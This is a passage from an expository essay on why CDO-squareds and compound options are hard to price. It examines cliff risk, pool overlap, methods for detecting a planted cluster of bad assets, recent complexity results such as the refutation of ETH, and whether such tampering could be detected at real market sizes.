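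With these inputs, an inner mezzanine tranche had about a 2% chance of default and got the lowest investment-grade rating. The mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared was rated AAA, the highest grade. The authors then changed the inputs:

- If the bonds' default probability was 10% instead of 5%, the inner mezzanine tranche lost 8% of its expected payoff. The one in the CDO-squared lost 50%, and its rating fell off the bottom of the scale.
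- If the default probability was 7.5%, the AAA rating on the CDO-squared's mezzanine tranche dropped to the BBB range.
- If the correlation within pools was 0.6 instead of 0.2, that tranche lost about a quarter of its expected payoff.

Whetten and Adelson found the same pattern in a CDO-squared built from five pools of 50 companies. When they raised the annual default rate from 1.0% to 1.5%, the chance that the investors would lose everything rose from 0.6% to 41.2%. They call this cliff risk. It arises because each layer of tranching makes losses rise more steeply as defaults increase, and the second layer is applied to losses that already rise steeply.

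This sensitivity exists even when the seller is honest and has no private information. The bank may believe the wrong default rate too, and lose money on the tranches it keeps. The computation is also easy, since a buyer with a simulation program can try several default rates in an afternoon and see how much the answer changes. The hard part is knowing which rate is right, and Coval and colleagues note that there was little history to go by for subprime mortgages.

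### The same names in several pools

CDO-squareds are also risky because their inner pools often share borrowers. Many of these deals used credit default swaps, and dealers actively traded swaps on only a limited number of companies, so the same companies kept appearing. In a case study in GlobalCapital's *CDO Squareds*, ten inner portfolios have an average overlap of 27.5%. If a company in two pools defaults, both pools take losses, so tranches that look diversified tend to fail together.

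In Whetten and Adelson's scenarios, the number of defaults needed to wipe out the investors in the CDO-squared depends on which companies default. It takes 23 if the defaults spread evenly over the five pools, 12 if the companies that appear in two pools default first, and 7 if all the defaults happen in one pool. Whetten and Adelson consider the last case very unlikely.

They also simulated a deal in which 50 of the 200 companies were in two pools, and reported that the expected loss rose from 6.2% to 37.4%. The second figure cannot be right. By their own results, each of the five inner tranches has a 6.7% chance of any loss, and overlap does not change that. The chance that at least one of them loses money is therefore at most 33.5%. The CDO-squared loses nothing unless one of them does, so its expected loss cannot exceed 33.5% either. Overlap does make simultaneous failures more likely,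 but this simulation does not reliably show how much.

Overlap also complicates pricing. In *The challenge of CDO squared*, the consultant James Wood explains that the order of defaults matters when only some names appear in several pools. He doubts there is an efficient shortcut to full simulation for deals with a lot of overlap.

Unlike correlation, overlap is visible in the deal documents throughout the life of the deal, so a buyer can list the names in each pool and count the repeats. Sellers can also design pools to limit overlap. Arora and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by Flener, Pearson, Reyna and Sivertsson on designing CDO-squareds with constraint programming, in which software searches for an arrangement that satisfies a set of rules. Arora and colleagues consider such design criteria too weak to prevent tampering. A limit on how much any two pools share would rule out the dense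 cluster in the example above, but a thinner cluster can stay within that limit.

### A billion pages, or four million

A buyer who wants to check the contents of a CDO-squared must also read the paperwork. *Rethinking the financial network* (Haldane, 2009), a speech by the Bank of England's then executive director for financial stability, estimated that an investor would have to read more than a billion pages to understand a CDO-squared fully. That estimate is about 300 times too high.

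Haldane assumed that a CDO-squared has a 300-page prospectus and contains tranches of 125 CDOs. Each of those CDOs has its own 300-page prospectus and contains 150 mortgage-backed securities, each with a 200-page prospectus. One inner CDO therefore requires reading 300 + 150 × 200 = 30,300 pages, the figure Haldane gives for an investor in a single CDO. For 125 of them, plus the outer prospectus, the total is about 3.8 million pages. Haldane's total is 1.125 billion because his formula multiplies the 300 pages of the inner prospectus by the 200 pages of the mortgage prospectus instead of adding them.

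Even the corrected page count would take one analyst about 63 years of full-time work at two minutes a page. But the reading grows only in proportion to the number of documents, so a hundred analysts could finish in under eight months, whereas a hundred times as many analysts would barely help in a search for a planted cluster. A database of the pools' contents would also make most of the reading unnecessary.

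### Options on options

Layering can also make a contract hard to price even when buyer and seller have the same information. *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* (Braverman and Pasricha, 2014) proved this for options on a single asset whose behaviour everyone can model perfectly. A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price on a fixed date, and a call option is the right to buy it. A compound option is an option on another option.

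In their proof, the underlying asset pays $1 or nothing, depending on *n* coin flips that the market sees one at a time. A public formula determines the payoff, and anyone can evaluate it once all the coins have landed. The first layer of the contract is a pair of puts, each giving the right to sell the asset for 50 cents just before the last flip. There are two cases:

- If the asset will pay nothing however the last coin lands, each put is worth 50 cents and the pair is worth $1.
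- If at least one result of the last flip makes the asset pay, its expected value is at least 50 cents, and the puts are worthless.

The pair is therefore worth $1 exactly when no result of the last flip makes the formula true. Each further layer is a pair of puts on the pair below it, exercisable one flip earlier. With an even number of layers, the top one is worth $1 if, for every result of the first flip, there is some result of the second such that, for every result of the third, and so on, the formula is true. Otherwise it is worth nothing. Deciding which value it has is like deciding whether a player has a winning strategy in a long game.

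The problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

Nesting makes pricing hard here partly because it magnifies the effect of rare events on the price. In a similar chain of call options, the contract is worth $1 if the formula is true for every combination of flips, and nothing otherwise. With 30 flips, a single combination out of about a billion can make the contract worthless, and a simulation would probably miss it.

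Nesting also makes the price depend on future market expectations. For example, the value of an option on an option depends on the inner option's value at a later date, which depends on what the market expects then. Anyone pricing it by simulation therefore has to simulate many further futures within each simulated future.

Braverman and Pasricha measured how fast this work grows for contracts with a fixed number of layers. They considered a tranche that pays according to the price of the tranche below it, where each tranche covers a price range of width δ. Pricing *k* layers takes about (1/δ)²ᵏ simulations, ignoring constant factors. If δ is one thousandth, three layers need about 10¹⁸ simulations and four need about 10²⁴, which would take roughly 30 years and 30 million years at a billion simulations a second.

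Part of this work is needed because the layers magnify tiny price differences. But the work still grows exponentially with the number of layers when every intermediate price is 0 or 1, which rules out such differences. The bound doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, but it applies only to methods that sample the model's outcomes without examining its formulas.

These results have little bearing on the CDO-squareds that banks sold. In the Princeton model and in the simulations by Coval and colleagues, a CDO-squared's payout depends on which loans default, not on the market price of its inner tranches. Anyone with a model of defaults can run one set of simulations, pass the losses through both layers and average the results. Even if the Braverman and Pasricha bound did apply, two layers with a typical tranche width of 5% would need only about 160,000 simulations. Simulation still does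 not reveal a planted cluster, because buyers do not know which classes are lemons.

### What more data or better models would cure

Better models and longer records would reduce the errors from wrong default rates and correlations. Luo, Tang and Wang (2009) tested a model with a hidden common factor that can raise many borrowers' default risk at once in *CDO (Mis)Pricing*. They concluded that this model, estimated with adequate historical data, would have led to fewer AAA ratings. Some uncertainty would remain, because correlations change over time and new kinds of loans have no history.

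Overlap and paperwork need no new theory. Buyers could deal with both if sellers published the contents of every pool in machine-readable form.

Writing contracts with fewer layers would make compound options easier to price. More data would not help, since the proof already assumes the buyer has a perfect model. Braverman and Pasricha leave open whether limiting leverage, meaning how far a contract can magnify small changes, would also work.

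Full disclosure does not always make a financial system easy to assess, either. In *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks*, Hemenway and Khanna (2018) studied institutions that own shares in one another and suffer an extra loss if their value falls below a threshold. They proved that working out how many institutions a limited fall in asset prices could bring down is NP-hard, even for a regulator who knows every holding. Their proof uses the problem of finding a fully connected patch in a two-sided graph, which is closely related to finding a planted cluster. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that real networks are hard to assess.

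A buyer with a list of the lemon classes could expose a planted cluster by counting the lemons in every CDO in a single pass, whether there are one or two layers. A better default model or published pool contents would not expose it, since the Princeton buyers already have both.

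## The evidence that no fast detection method exists

The theorems about one and two layers of pooling apply only if no fast method can tell rigged portfolios from honest ones, and nobody has proved that. People often say, wrongly, that finding the planted cluster is NP-complete and that a fast method would therefore prove that P equals NP.

The confusion comes from a related problem, densest *k*-subgraph, which is to find the *k* points of a graph with the most links among them. It is NP-hard because it includes the problem of finding a clique, a group in which every pair is linked. But NP-hardness only describes the worst case, and the Princeton proof requires random portfolios to be hard to check.

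Proofs that random instances of a problem are hard usually convert random instances of one problem into random instances of another. This is difficult because the converted instances must have exactly the right kind of randomness. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of random 4-SAT and random 3-SAT, two versions of the same logic puzzle. Even though they differ only in the length of their rules, nobody knows how to convert the task of showing that a puzzle has no solution from one version to the other.

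The evidence for the Princeton assumption is therefore indirect. Every known detection method fails past some point, and researchers have proved that certain broad families of methods must fail.

### Counting shared classes and four-cycles

Counting links, the simplest test, cannot detect the cluster because every CDO has *D* links and every asset class has *C* loans, whether or not it is in the cluster.

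A buyer can instead compare pairs of CDOs. Leaving out constants, two honest CDOs share *D*²/*N* classes on average, with a chance variation of *D*/√*N*, and two rigged ones share about *d*²/*n* more. The comparison works only if this excess is larger than the chance variation. When *d* is about √*D*, as the proof requires, that means *n* must be smaller than √*N*. A bank can avoid detection this way by spreading the cluster over more than √*N* classes, and the assumption covers only clusters spread that widely.

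Even if no single pair stands out, the total overlap may. A buyer can measure it by counting four-cycles, each of which consists of two CDOs and two classes with all four possible links between them, like CDOs A and B and classes 1 and 6 in the small example. A random cluster adds about (*md*²/*n*)² four-cycles, while the number in an honest portfolio varies by about *MD*²/*N*. (If honest CDOs typically share several classes, the buyer has to subtract the expected overlap first.) Counting four-cycles therefore works if (*md*²/*n*)² is well above *MD*²/*N*, but the assumption rules this out.

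The sizes given earlier for the CDO-squared theorems do not quite satisfy this condition. With *M* = *N*^0.8, *D* = *N*^0.3, *n* = *N*^0.8, *m* = *N*^0.7 and *d* = 6√*D*, both quantities grow like *N*^0.4, but the factor of 6 makes the extra four-cycles far exceed what chance would explain. A buyer could therefore detect the cluster in a large portfolio. A slightly smaller cluster, with *m* = *N*^0.65, satisfies the condition. The extra four-cycles are then too few to distinguish from chance variation, and the lemon cost without tampering still tends to zero.

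### Semidefinite programming

A buyer can also represent the portfolio as a table with a row for each CDO, a column for each class, and a 1 wherever the two are linked. The buyer can then subtract the average entry from every entry and compute the table's largest singular value, which measures the strongest simple pattern of rows and columns. Without a planted cluster, this value is about √*D* + √*C*. A planted cluster contributes about *d*√(*m*/*n*), so it stands out if *md*²/*n* is larger than both *D* and *C*.

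Semidefinite programming is a more flexible version of this calculation. It replaces each yes-or-no decision about whether a CDO or class belongs to a cluster with a vector. This makes the problem easy to solve but also allows solutions that match no real cluster. If even the best solution scores lower than a cluster would, the buyer knows that the portfolio is clean. On random portfolios, the basic program stops working at about the same point as the singular value.

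Counting four-cycles is at least as sensitive to a random cluster, because *md*²/*n* has to exceed only √(*DC*). With 400 loans per CDO and 100 per class, that is 200 instead of 400. But a bank could arrange the links in its cluster so that no two rigged CDOs share more than one class there, and the cluster would then contain no four-cycles. The semidefinite program would still detect it above the higher limit, because that method depends on how many links the cluster has, not on their arrangement.

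### The log-density method

*Detecting High Log-Densities* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2010) gives the strongest general method for detecting a dense cluster in a graph. If a graph has *N* points and each has about *N*^α links, its log-density is α. For example, a graph with a million points and a thousand links per point has log-density ½, because a thousand is the square root of a million. Similarly, a cluster of *k* points, each linked to about *k*^β others in the cluster, has log-density β. Bhaskara and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time method can detect the cluster whenever β is greater than α by a fixed amount. The running time is *N* to a power proportional to 1/(β − α), so it grows rapidly as β approaches α.

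The method counts small tree-shaped patterns. For a log-density of ⅔, it takes every group of three points and counts their common neighbours. In a random graph at or below that log-density, no group has more than about log *N* common neighbours. If a cluster has a higher log-density, some group in it has many more. For a log-density of ½, the method counts the common neighbours of each pair of points, which is the same test as comparing pairs of CDOs. Other fractions need longer trees, in which side branches grow from a central path.

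Trees are harder for a seller to avoid than other patterns. By a counting argument, any sufficiently dense cluster, however the seller arranges it, contains some set of points that are the end points of unusually many of these trees. A seller can, however, build a dense cluster that avoids another pattern, such as a four-cycle, entirely.

The method stops working when the cluster's log-density falls below that of the whole graph. In a graph of a million points, where each pair is linked with probability one in a thousand, a point in a cluster of 1,000 would have about one link to the others by chance. The seller can raise this to nearly 32, the fourth root of a million, before the log-density method detects the cluster. Bhaskara and colleagues tried several other techniques on this case, including semidefinite programming, and none did better. They describe this threshold as a barrier to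 further progress. Just below it, they have a method that takes 2 to the power *N*^O(ε) steps, where ε measures how far below the threshold the cluster lies. This is much faster than exhaustive search, but the running time is still not polynomial.

The table compares the four methods, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The log-density condition is for a portfolio with equal numbers of CDOs and classes, and a cluster of *k* CDOs and *k* classes.

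| Method | Detects the cluster if | Why the assumed clusters escape |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs of CDOs | *d*²/*n* > *D*/√*N* | *d* is about √*D* and *n* is above √*N* |
| Counting four-cycles | (*md*²/*n*)² > *MD*²/*N* | The assumption requires the opposite |
| Semidefinite programming | *md*²/*n* > both *D* and *C* | This limit is never lower than the one for four-cycles |
| Log-density | log *d* / log *k* > log *D* / log *N* | *d* is about √*D* and *k* is above √*N* |

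The assumption is that detection becomes infeasible almost exactly where the known methods stop working. That is natural for a conjecture about the limits of computation, but it means that a slightly better method could disprove the assumption.

### Use in cryptography

In *Public-Key Cryptography from Different Assumptions* (2010), Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson built an encryption scheme on a similar problem. The public key is a two-sided graph, and the secret key is the location of a small abnormal patch hidden in it. Anyone who could find such patches quickly could read the messages.

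Cryptographers look hard for weaknesses in one another's assumptions, so the encryption scheme's survival is some evidence for the assumption behind it. That evidence is limited, because the scheme is a theoretical proposal that protects no real traffic and has had far less scrutiny than the systems that do. Its hidden patch also contains only about log *N* points, whereas the bank's cluster must contain more than the square root of the total. A fast method for finding either one might therefore not work on the other.

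### Lower bounds for sum-of-squares methods

The sum-of-squares hierarchy is a series of increasingly powerful semidefinite programs. The basic program checks that decisions about pairs of points are consistent. At degree *t*, the program checks roughly all groups of *t* points, and its running time is about *N* raised to a power proportional to *t*. For many problems, no known polynomial-time method does better, so a proof that the hierarchy fails on a problem is strong evidence that the problem is hard.

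Such a proof constructs a false solution for a random graph that has no dense cluster. The solution looks like a dense cluster in every small group of points that the program checks, so the program cannot rule one out.

*Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest k-Subgraph* (Jones, Potechin, Rajendran and Xu, 2023) shows that the sum-of-squares hierarchy fails on dense clusters throughout the range in which the log-density method fails, even at a degree that grows like a small power of the number of points. The theorem covers clusters of up to the square root of the number of points, while the Princeton assumption concerns somewhat larger clusters. The two ranges meet at the boundary, so the theorem supports the assumption but does not cover the portfolios it describes.

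### Low-degree polynomial bounds

Many tests amount to calculating a polynomial. If each possible link is a variable that equals 1 when the link exists and 0 when it does not, the number of four-cycles is a polynomial of degree four. Buhai and colleagues define the low-degree advantage as the largest value, over all polynomials *f* up to a given degree, of

(average of *f* on rigged graphs − average of *f* on honest graphs) / (standard deviation of *f* on honest graphs).

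If the advantage is close to zero, no such polynomial can reliably separate the two kinds of graph. Researchers usually consider degrees slightly above log *N*, because polynomials of that degree can approximate most known fast algorithms.

Dhawan, Mao and Wein applied this approach to planted dense subgraphs in *Detection of Dense Subhypergraphs by Low-Degree Polynomials* (2023). They found that for clusters smaller than the square root of the number of nodes in the graph, low-degree polynomials fail exactly where the log-density method does. For larger clusters, they fail where counting all the links stops working. This second limit does not apply to CDOs, because honest and rigged portfolios have the same total number of links.

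A rough calculation can fill part of the gap. Take any fixed pattern made of *a* CDOs, *b* classes and *e* links. If the buyer corrects the counts for what an honest portfolio would contain, the cluster's signal relative to chance variation is about

*m*ᵃ*n*ᵇ(*d*/*n*)ᵉ / √(*M*ᵃ*N*ᵇ(*D*/*N*)ᵉ).

For a four-cycle, *a* = *b* = 2 and *e* = 4, which again gives the ratio of (*md*²/*n*)² to *MD*²/*N*. Patterns in which some CDO or class has only one link add nothing, because the bank has equalised the number of links. In every other pattern, each CDO and each class has at least two links, so *e* is at least 2*a* and at least 2*b*. Under the conditions of the assumption, the formula then gives a signal no stronger than the four-cycle's, which tends to zero.

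So no fixed pattern improves on counting four-cycles in the range that matters for CDOs. This result is weaker than a full low-degree bound, which would also cover patterns whose size grows with the portfolio and combinations of very many patterns.

### The disproved low-degree conjectures

A low-degree bound rules out one family of methods. To conclude that all fast methods fail, researchers relied on a conjecture that Hopkins put forward in his 2018 doctoral thesis. In its polynomial-time form, it holds that if the advantage stays bounded up to a degree slightly above log *N*, no polynomial-time test can reliably tell the two kinds of graph apart. It has three conditions:

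- In the honest graph, all links are independent.
- The hidden structure does not depend on how the points are labelled.
- The test must still work after someone redraws a fixed share of the links at random.

The third condition excludes a known exception. Low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish a random system of equations in zeros and ones from one with a hidden solution, but Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, can do so quickly. Gaussian elimination fails if even a small share of the equations contain errors. A broader form of the conjecture linked higher degrees to longer running times.

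Buhai and colleagues disproved the broader form in 2025. In their counterexample, the links encode the values of a hidden polynomial, as in an error-correcting code. Any small set of links looks perfectly random, so the low-degree advantage is exactly zero up to a degree close to *N*. A decoding algorithm can still find the polynomial despite the noise. For ordinary graphs it takes quasi-polynomial time, about *N* to the power log *N*, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than would be possible if the conjecture were true. For two-sided graphs, the kind that describes CDOs, it takes only polynomial time.

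In July 2026, Mao disproved the polynomial-time form in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. Mao (2026) gives each point a hidden list of zeros and ones, and a formula applied to the lists of two points determines whether they are linked. Again, any small set of links looks like independent coin tosses. To detect the structure, Mao takes a small part of the table of links, extends it with products of its entries and counts the independent columns. A random graph has no redundant columns, but the hidden formula creates some, and they remain when the level of noise is low. The test takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

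In both counterexamples, a formula determines every link before the noise is added, and the test works by recovering the formula or detecting its consequences. A planted cluster has no such formula and is only a region where links are more likely. Once the seller has chosen the region, the links inside it are independent random draws, so there is nothing to decode and no reason for columns to become redundant. Neither paper offers a faster way to find such a cluster.

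The low-degree bounds on planted clusters are still correct, but they are weaker evidence than they seemed in 2024. Researchers could then cite a general conjecture with no known counterexample, but now they have to argue case by case that a problem contains no hidden algebraic structure. Buhai and colleagues still regard a vanishing advantage as evidence of hardness, and Mao suggests that a valid general conjecture needs a further condition. CDO portfolios never fitted the old conjecture exactly, because each CDO has a fixed number of links, so its links are not independent.

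### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), another long-standing assumption about hard problems, was disproved in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* switches that can each be on or off. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. The goal is to determine whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ steps. ETH states that, for some fixed positive *c*, every method needs at least 2 to the power *cn* steps in the worst case.

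OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* on 26 October that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation at about the same time. The result is secure. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked its proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The computer scientist Ryan Williams then recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves to help explain it. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the group plans a fully human-readable proof, an online review meeting by the end of the year and an in-person one in 2027. A simpler refutation had appeared by 28 November, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

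The new algorithms are faster only for puzzles whose size far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is below 2^300. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves its main bound does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) looked for improvements to Anthropic's approach and found that no algorithm of its type gains anything below about 2^6,000 variables.

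The refutation does remove the support for one well-known result about dense subgraphs. Manurangsi's *Almost-Polynomial Ratio ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (2017) proved that if ETH holds, no polynomial-time method can always come within a factor of *N* to the power 1/(log log *N*)ᶜ of the densest subgraph, for some fixed positive *c*. For comparison, the method of Bhaskara and colleagues comes within a factor of about *N*^¼. Manurangsi's proof is still valid, but because ETH is false, it no longer rules out any method.

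That gives buyers no new method, for three reasons:

- Manurangsi showed that a good approximation method would refute ETH. The converse does not follow, and ETH fell by another route.
- His theorem concerned the worst possible graphs, and the Princeton proof never used it.
- The new algorithms are far from polynomial. Anthropic's approach takes 2 to the power O(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*) steps, an exponent only slightly smaller than *n*. Just below the log-density barrier, the 2010 method for planted clusters is already much faster than that.

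The new algorithms also work on many other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several, including finding the largest set of points with no links between them. But in every case they only reduce the running time from exponential to slightly less than exponential, so they don't contradict the assumption about CDOs, which rules out only polynomial-time methods.

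Some worst-case results also survive. Bhaskara and colleagues cite two theorems, by Feige and by Khot, that rule out polynomial-time methods for getting as close as one likes to the densest subgraph. Feige assumed that it is hard to show that random 3-SAT puzzles have no solution. Khot assumed that some NP problems need more than 2 to the power *n*^ε steps for some positive ε. To threaten Khot's assumption, an algorithm would have to reduce the exponent from *n* to a smaller power of *n*, and then to ever smaller ones. According to *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), the new algorithms do not achieve even the first of these reductions, and they leave intact an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which rules it out.

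### Recent work on the planted problem itself

As of 7 October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results by OpenAI's models in theoretical computer science, and none of the headings mentions planted cliques or dense subgraphs. The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard even to approximate, but again only in the worst case.

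Published work may also lag behind what AI companies know. Basu and Sabin quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in November that he was "virtually certain" the companies were holding back major cryptographic results. He did not say which problems those results concern.

ETH matters here mainly as a precedent. Many specialists believed it because nobody had found a faster algorithm in 27 years, and much of the case for the planted-cluster assumption is likewise that nobody has found a fast method. The assumption has also received less attention than ETH. Refuting it would take a larger improvement than the one that refuted ETH, because the new method would have to run in polynomial time. Such a method could still be practical. Mao's test, which overturned a widely used conjecture, takes about as long as reading the input.

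## Detection at real market sizes and after losses

The hardness assumption concerns portfolios that grow without limit, but banks sold finite ones, and a search that is infeasible in a huge portfolio may take seconds in a small one. The 2012 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* states that most of its effects are "already significant at magnitude of thousands". The magazine version describes sellers who construct thousands of products.

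The real market was smaller. *Collateral damage*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, estimates that all the banks together issued 727 publicly traded CDOs backed by asset-backed securities, the kind that contributed most to the panic of August 2007. The count excludes private deals.

### The objections of 2009

Princeton CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a 2009 blog post by the computer scientist Andrew Appel, describes a seller who builds 1,000 CDOs from 1,000 asset classes. Appel concluded that even the most alert buyer could not check them. A commenter, Keith Irwin, objected that nobody had worked out how long the check would take. He wanted the researchers to collect industry figures and time the computation, because many problems that are hard in general are easy in practice. He also asked whether an approximate price might be good enough.

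The computer scientist Richard Lipton raised both points in *Helping Wall Street Cheat With Theory* (2009). He added that finding a patch planted in a random graph may be easier than the general problem.

In his reply to Irwin, Boaz Barak accepted that the paper had not studied actual derivatives, but argued that if pricing is hard in a simple model, real-world complications should only make it harder. This doesn't answer the objection about size. A buyer only needs to price the portfolio on offer, which may be small, and doesn't need a method that can price every possible portfolio, including the hard ones.

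Sanjeev Arora, replying to Lipton, conceded that for moderate sizes "there are probably ways to get around the intractability". He was still worried because rating agencies were not using such methods and because the market was too opaque for anyone to assemble the graph.

The agencies relied on Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many possible futures at random and averages the results. Allowing for lemons in a simulation requires guessing which classes are bad. If 100 of 1,000 classes are lemons, a random guess of 100 classes includes about 10 of them. A CDO with 60 lemons among its 100 loans then appears to have about 10, like any other CDO. The chance of guessing all 100 correctly is about one in 10¹⁴⁰. According to a footnote in the 2009 version, the agencies might therefore miss tampering even where it is easy to find.

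Arora's point about the graph is weaker, because a determined buyer could probably have assembled much of it, at least for public deals. The tests need the contents of every CDO a seller has issued, and the 2012 paper suggests that only law enforcement might get that much access. But *Collateral damage* identified its CDOs using Intex, a commercial source of data and valuation software.

These two replies explain why buyers did not find clusters, but they don't show that a buyer with the data and a computer would have failed to find them.

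Irwin asked about approximation. If tampering in large portfolios is undetectable, as assumed, then no feasible approximation can reveal the hidden loss, because one that did would also detect the tampering. For small portfolios, whether approximation works again depends on their size.

### A portfolio of 1,000 CDOs

Appel's example is small enough to test. Suppose each of the 1,000 CDOs holds 100 loans, so each class also has 100 loans, and 100 classes are lemons. Good loans default half the time, as in the Princeton model, and a binary CDO fails if more than 65 of its loans default. If the bank spreads its lemons at random, each CDO gets about 10, and about 17 of the 1,000 CDOs fail. If it instead puts 60 lemons into each of 166 CDOs, which uses nearly all of them, practically all 166 CDOs fail.

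A buyer can catch this by comparing pairs of CDOs, as long as the bank has tampered with at least two. Two untampered CDOs share about 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10 classes, with a standard deviation of about 3. Two tampered CDOs share about 60 × 60 / 100 = 36 lemon classes and 2 others, or 38 in all. In an untampered portfolio, the chance that any of the 499,500 pairs shares 30 or more classes is about one in a thousand. Checking every pair takes about 50 million steps, which a laptop can do in less than a second.

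The seller could use a less dense cluster. If each tampered CDO contains 30 lemons, it fails about 45% of the time, and two of them share only about 14 classes, which is not unusual. By a rough calculation, the singular-value test starts to detect these CDOs when there are about 20. A buyer with unlimited computing power would do little better, because random portfolios of this size already contain equally dense patches of 20 CDOs and 100 classes. Twenty such CDOs would add about seven failures to the 17 that happen anyway. The theorems concern the gap between what a buyer with unlimited computing power can detect and what a real buyer can, and this example has hardly any gap.

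The high default rate helps the buyer here, because when 50 defaults are already expected in a CDO, it takes many lemons to make it fail. Suppose instead that good loans default 5% of the time, 20 of the 1,000 classes are lemons, and a CDO fails if more than 14 of its loans default. With honest pooling, about three CDOs in 1,000 fail. A CDO with 12 lemons fails about 82% of the time. Two such CDOs share about 15 classes, but so do tens of thousands of pairs of honestly pooled CDOs.

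The singular-value test now misses the cluster until the bank has tampered with about 17 CDOs. Tampering with that many would add about 14 failures and cost buyers 1.4% of the promised payments, not much less than the 2% they would lose if the bank sold the loans individually.

But in a portfolio this small, a buyer can use a cruder search that checks random groups of four CDOs. About one group in 17 million lies entirely inside the cluster, and a computer can check that many in a reasonable time. In such a group, about 12 classes appear in at least three of the four CDOs, compared with about four in a typical honest group, and the buyer can use those classes to look for the rest of the cluster. In larger portfolios the buyer would need larger groups, and the search would soon become impractical.

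In 2009, Abraham Flaxman invited readers of his blog, Healthy Algorithms, to try the problem. His post, *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge*, includes code that produces either a random graph or a rigged one, with 1,000 CDOs, 1,000 classes and 500 links per CDO. In the rigged graph, 25 CDOs each get 15 links to a chosen set of 25 classes. Flaxman posted an example of each kind, and none of the comments offers a method that solves the puzzle.

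A flaw in the code makes the tampered CDOs easy to detect. For each one, the code draws 485 classes from the full list and then 15 from the chosen set, and about seven of the 15 repeat classes already drawn. The tampered CDOs therefore have about 493 links each, while all the others have exactly 500, so anyone who counts the links will find all 25.

Without the flaw, the puzzle would be practically impossible to solve. About 80% of the possible links inside the patch would exist, compared with 50% elsewhere. But a random graph with that many links should contain more than 10⁴⁰ patches of the same size and at least the same density. Even a buyer with unlimited computing power could not tell which graph was rigged, so neither version of the puzzle tests the theorem.

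### The sizes chosen for the CDO-squared

The theorems about CDO-squareds set *n* = *N*^0.8 and use *M* = *N*^0.8 inner CDOs of *D* = *N*^0.3 loans each. The bank plants *d* = 6√*D* lemons in each of *m* = *N*^0.7 of these CDOs. The 2009 version says it is easy to check that these sizes meet all the requirements for escaping detection. The 2012 version says only that they seem difficult for current algorithms.

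For *N* = 100,000 asset classes, the formulas give 10,000 CDOs of about 32 loans each, but about 34 lemons in each tampered CDO, which is more than it can hold. The formulas give consistent sizes only when *N* is much larger.

| Requirement | Smallest *N* |
|---|---|
| A pool can hold the lemons planted in it | about 154,000 |
| The bank has enough lemon loans for the whole cluster | about 3.5 billion |
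| Some smaller cluster can escape four-cycle counting and still satisfy the proof for binary CDO-squareds | about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The second row compares the 6*N*^0.85 lemon loans that the cluster needs with the 2*N*^0.9 that the bank has. The third row follows from the condition on four-cycles, which the published sizes violate by a factor of 1,296 (6⁴) at every *N*. To meet this condition, the bank has to reduce *m* to well below *N*^0.7/36, but the proof for binary CDO-squareds also requires *m* to be well above *N*^0.6. Both are possible only if *N*^0.1 is greater than 36. That puts *N* above about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, or several hundred thousand asset classes for every person alive. The slightly smaller cluster mentioned earlier, with *m* = *N*^0.65, does not meet the four-cycle condition until *N* is above 10³¹.

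A smaller cluster also earns the seller less. With tranched securities, the hidden loss is proportional to the number of tampered CDOs, so dividing *m* by 36 divides the profit by 36. A binary CDO-squared can still lose everything, but its threshold must then fall within a much narrower gap between the number of failures in honest portfolios and the number in rigged ones.

These limits are rough because the conditions leave out constant factors and the proof is conservative. In the earlier example of 1,250 CDOs, a threshold easily separates the honest portfolio from the rigged one, even though the numbers do not satisfy the proof's inequality. But the cluster in that example was plainly visible. Under the four-cycle condition, the bank could tamper with at most three of those CDOs. About five fail anyway when the lemons are spread at random, so no threshold could reliably separate the two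 cases.

The theorems describe what happens as *N* grows, so none of this contradicts them. But it means they give no reason to think a hidden cluster could have caused the failure of a CDO-squared of the size that banks sold.

### Searching after the defaults

A buyer who has lost money knows more than he did at the sale because he has seen which loans defaulted. Arora and colleagues call a search at the time of sale *ex ante* detection and one after the defaults *ex post* detection. Appel wrote that a buyer could not prove tampering even after the losses. In their 2010 slides, Arora and colleagues call this a "surprising and devastating answer" to the idea of a lemon law for derivatives, but the full paper supports a narrower claim.

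In the basic model, ex post detection is easy because lemons always default. A good class of 100 loans would default completely only about once in 10³⁰ times, so a class with no surviving loans is almost certainly a lemon. The buyer then only has to count how many of these classes each CDO contains. (This needs reasonably large classes. With three loans per class, one good class in eight would also default completely.)

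Failed CDOs also help reveal the cluster. If the safety margin is so wide that honest CDOs almost never fail, nearly every failed CDO belongs to it.

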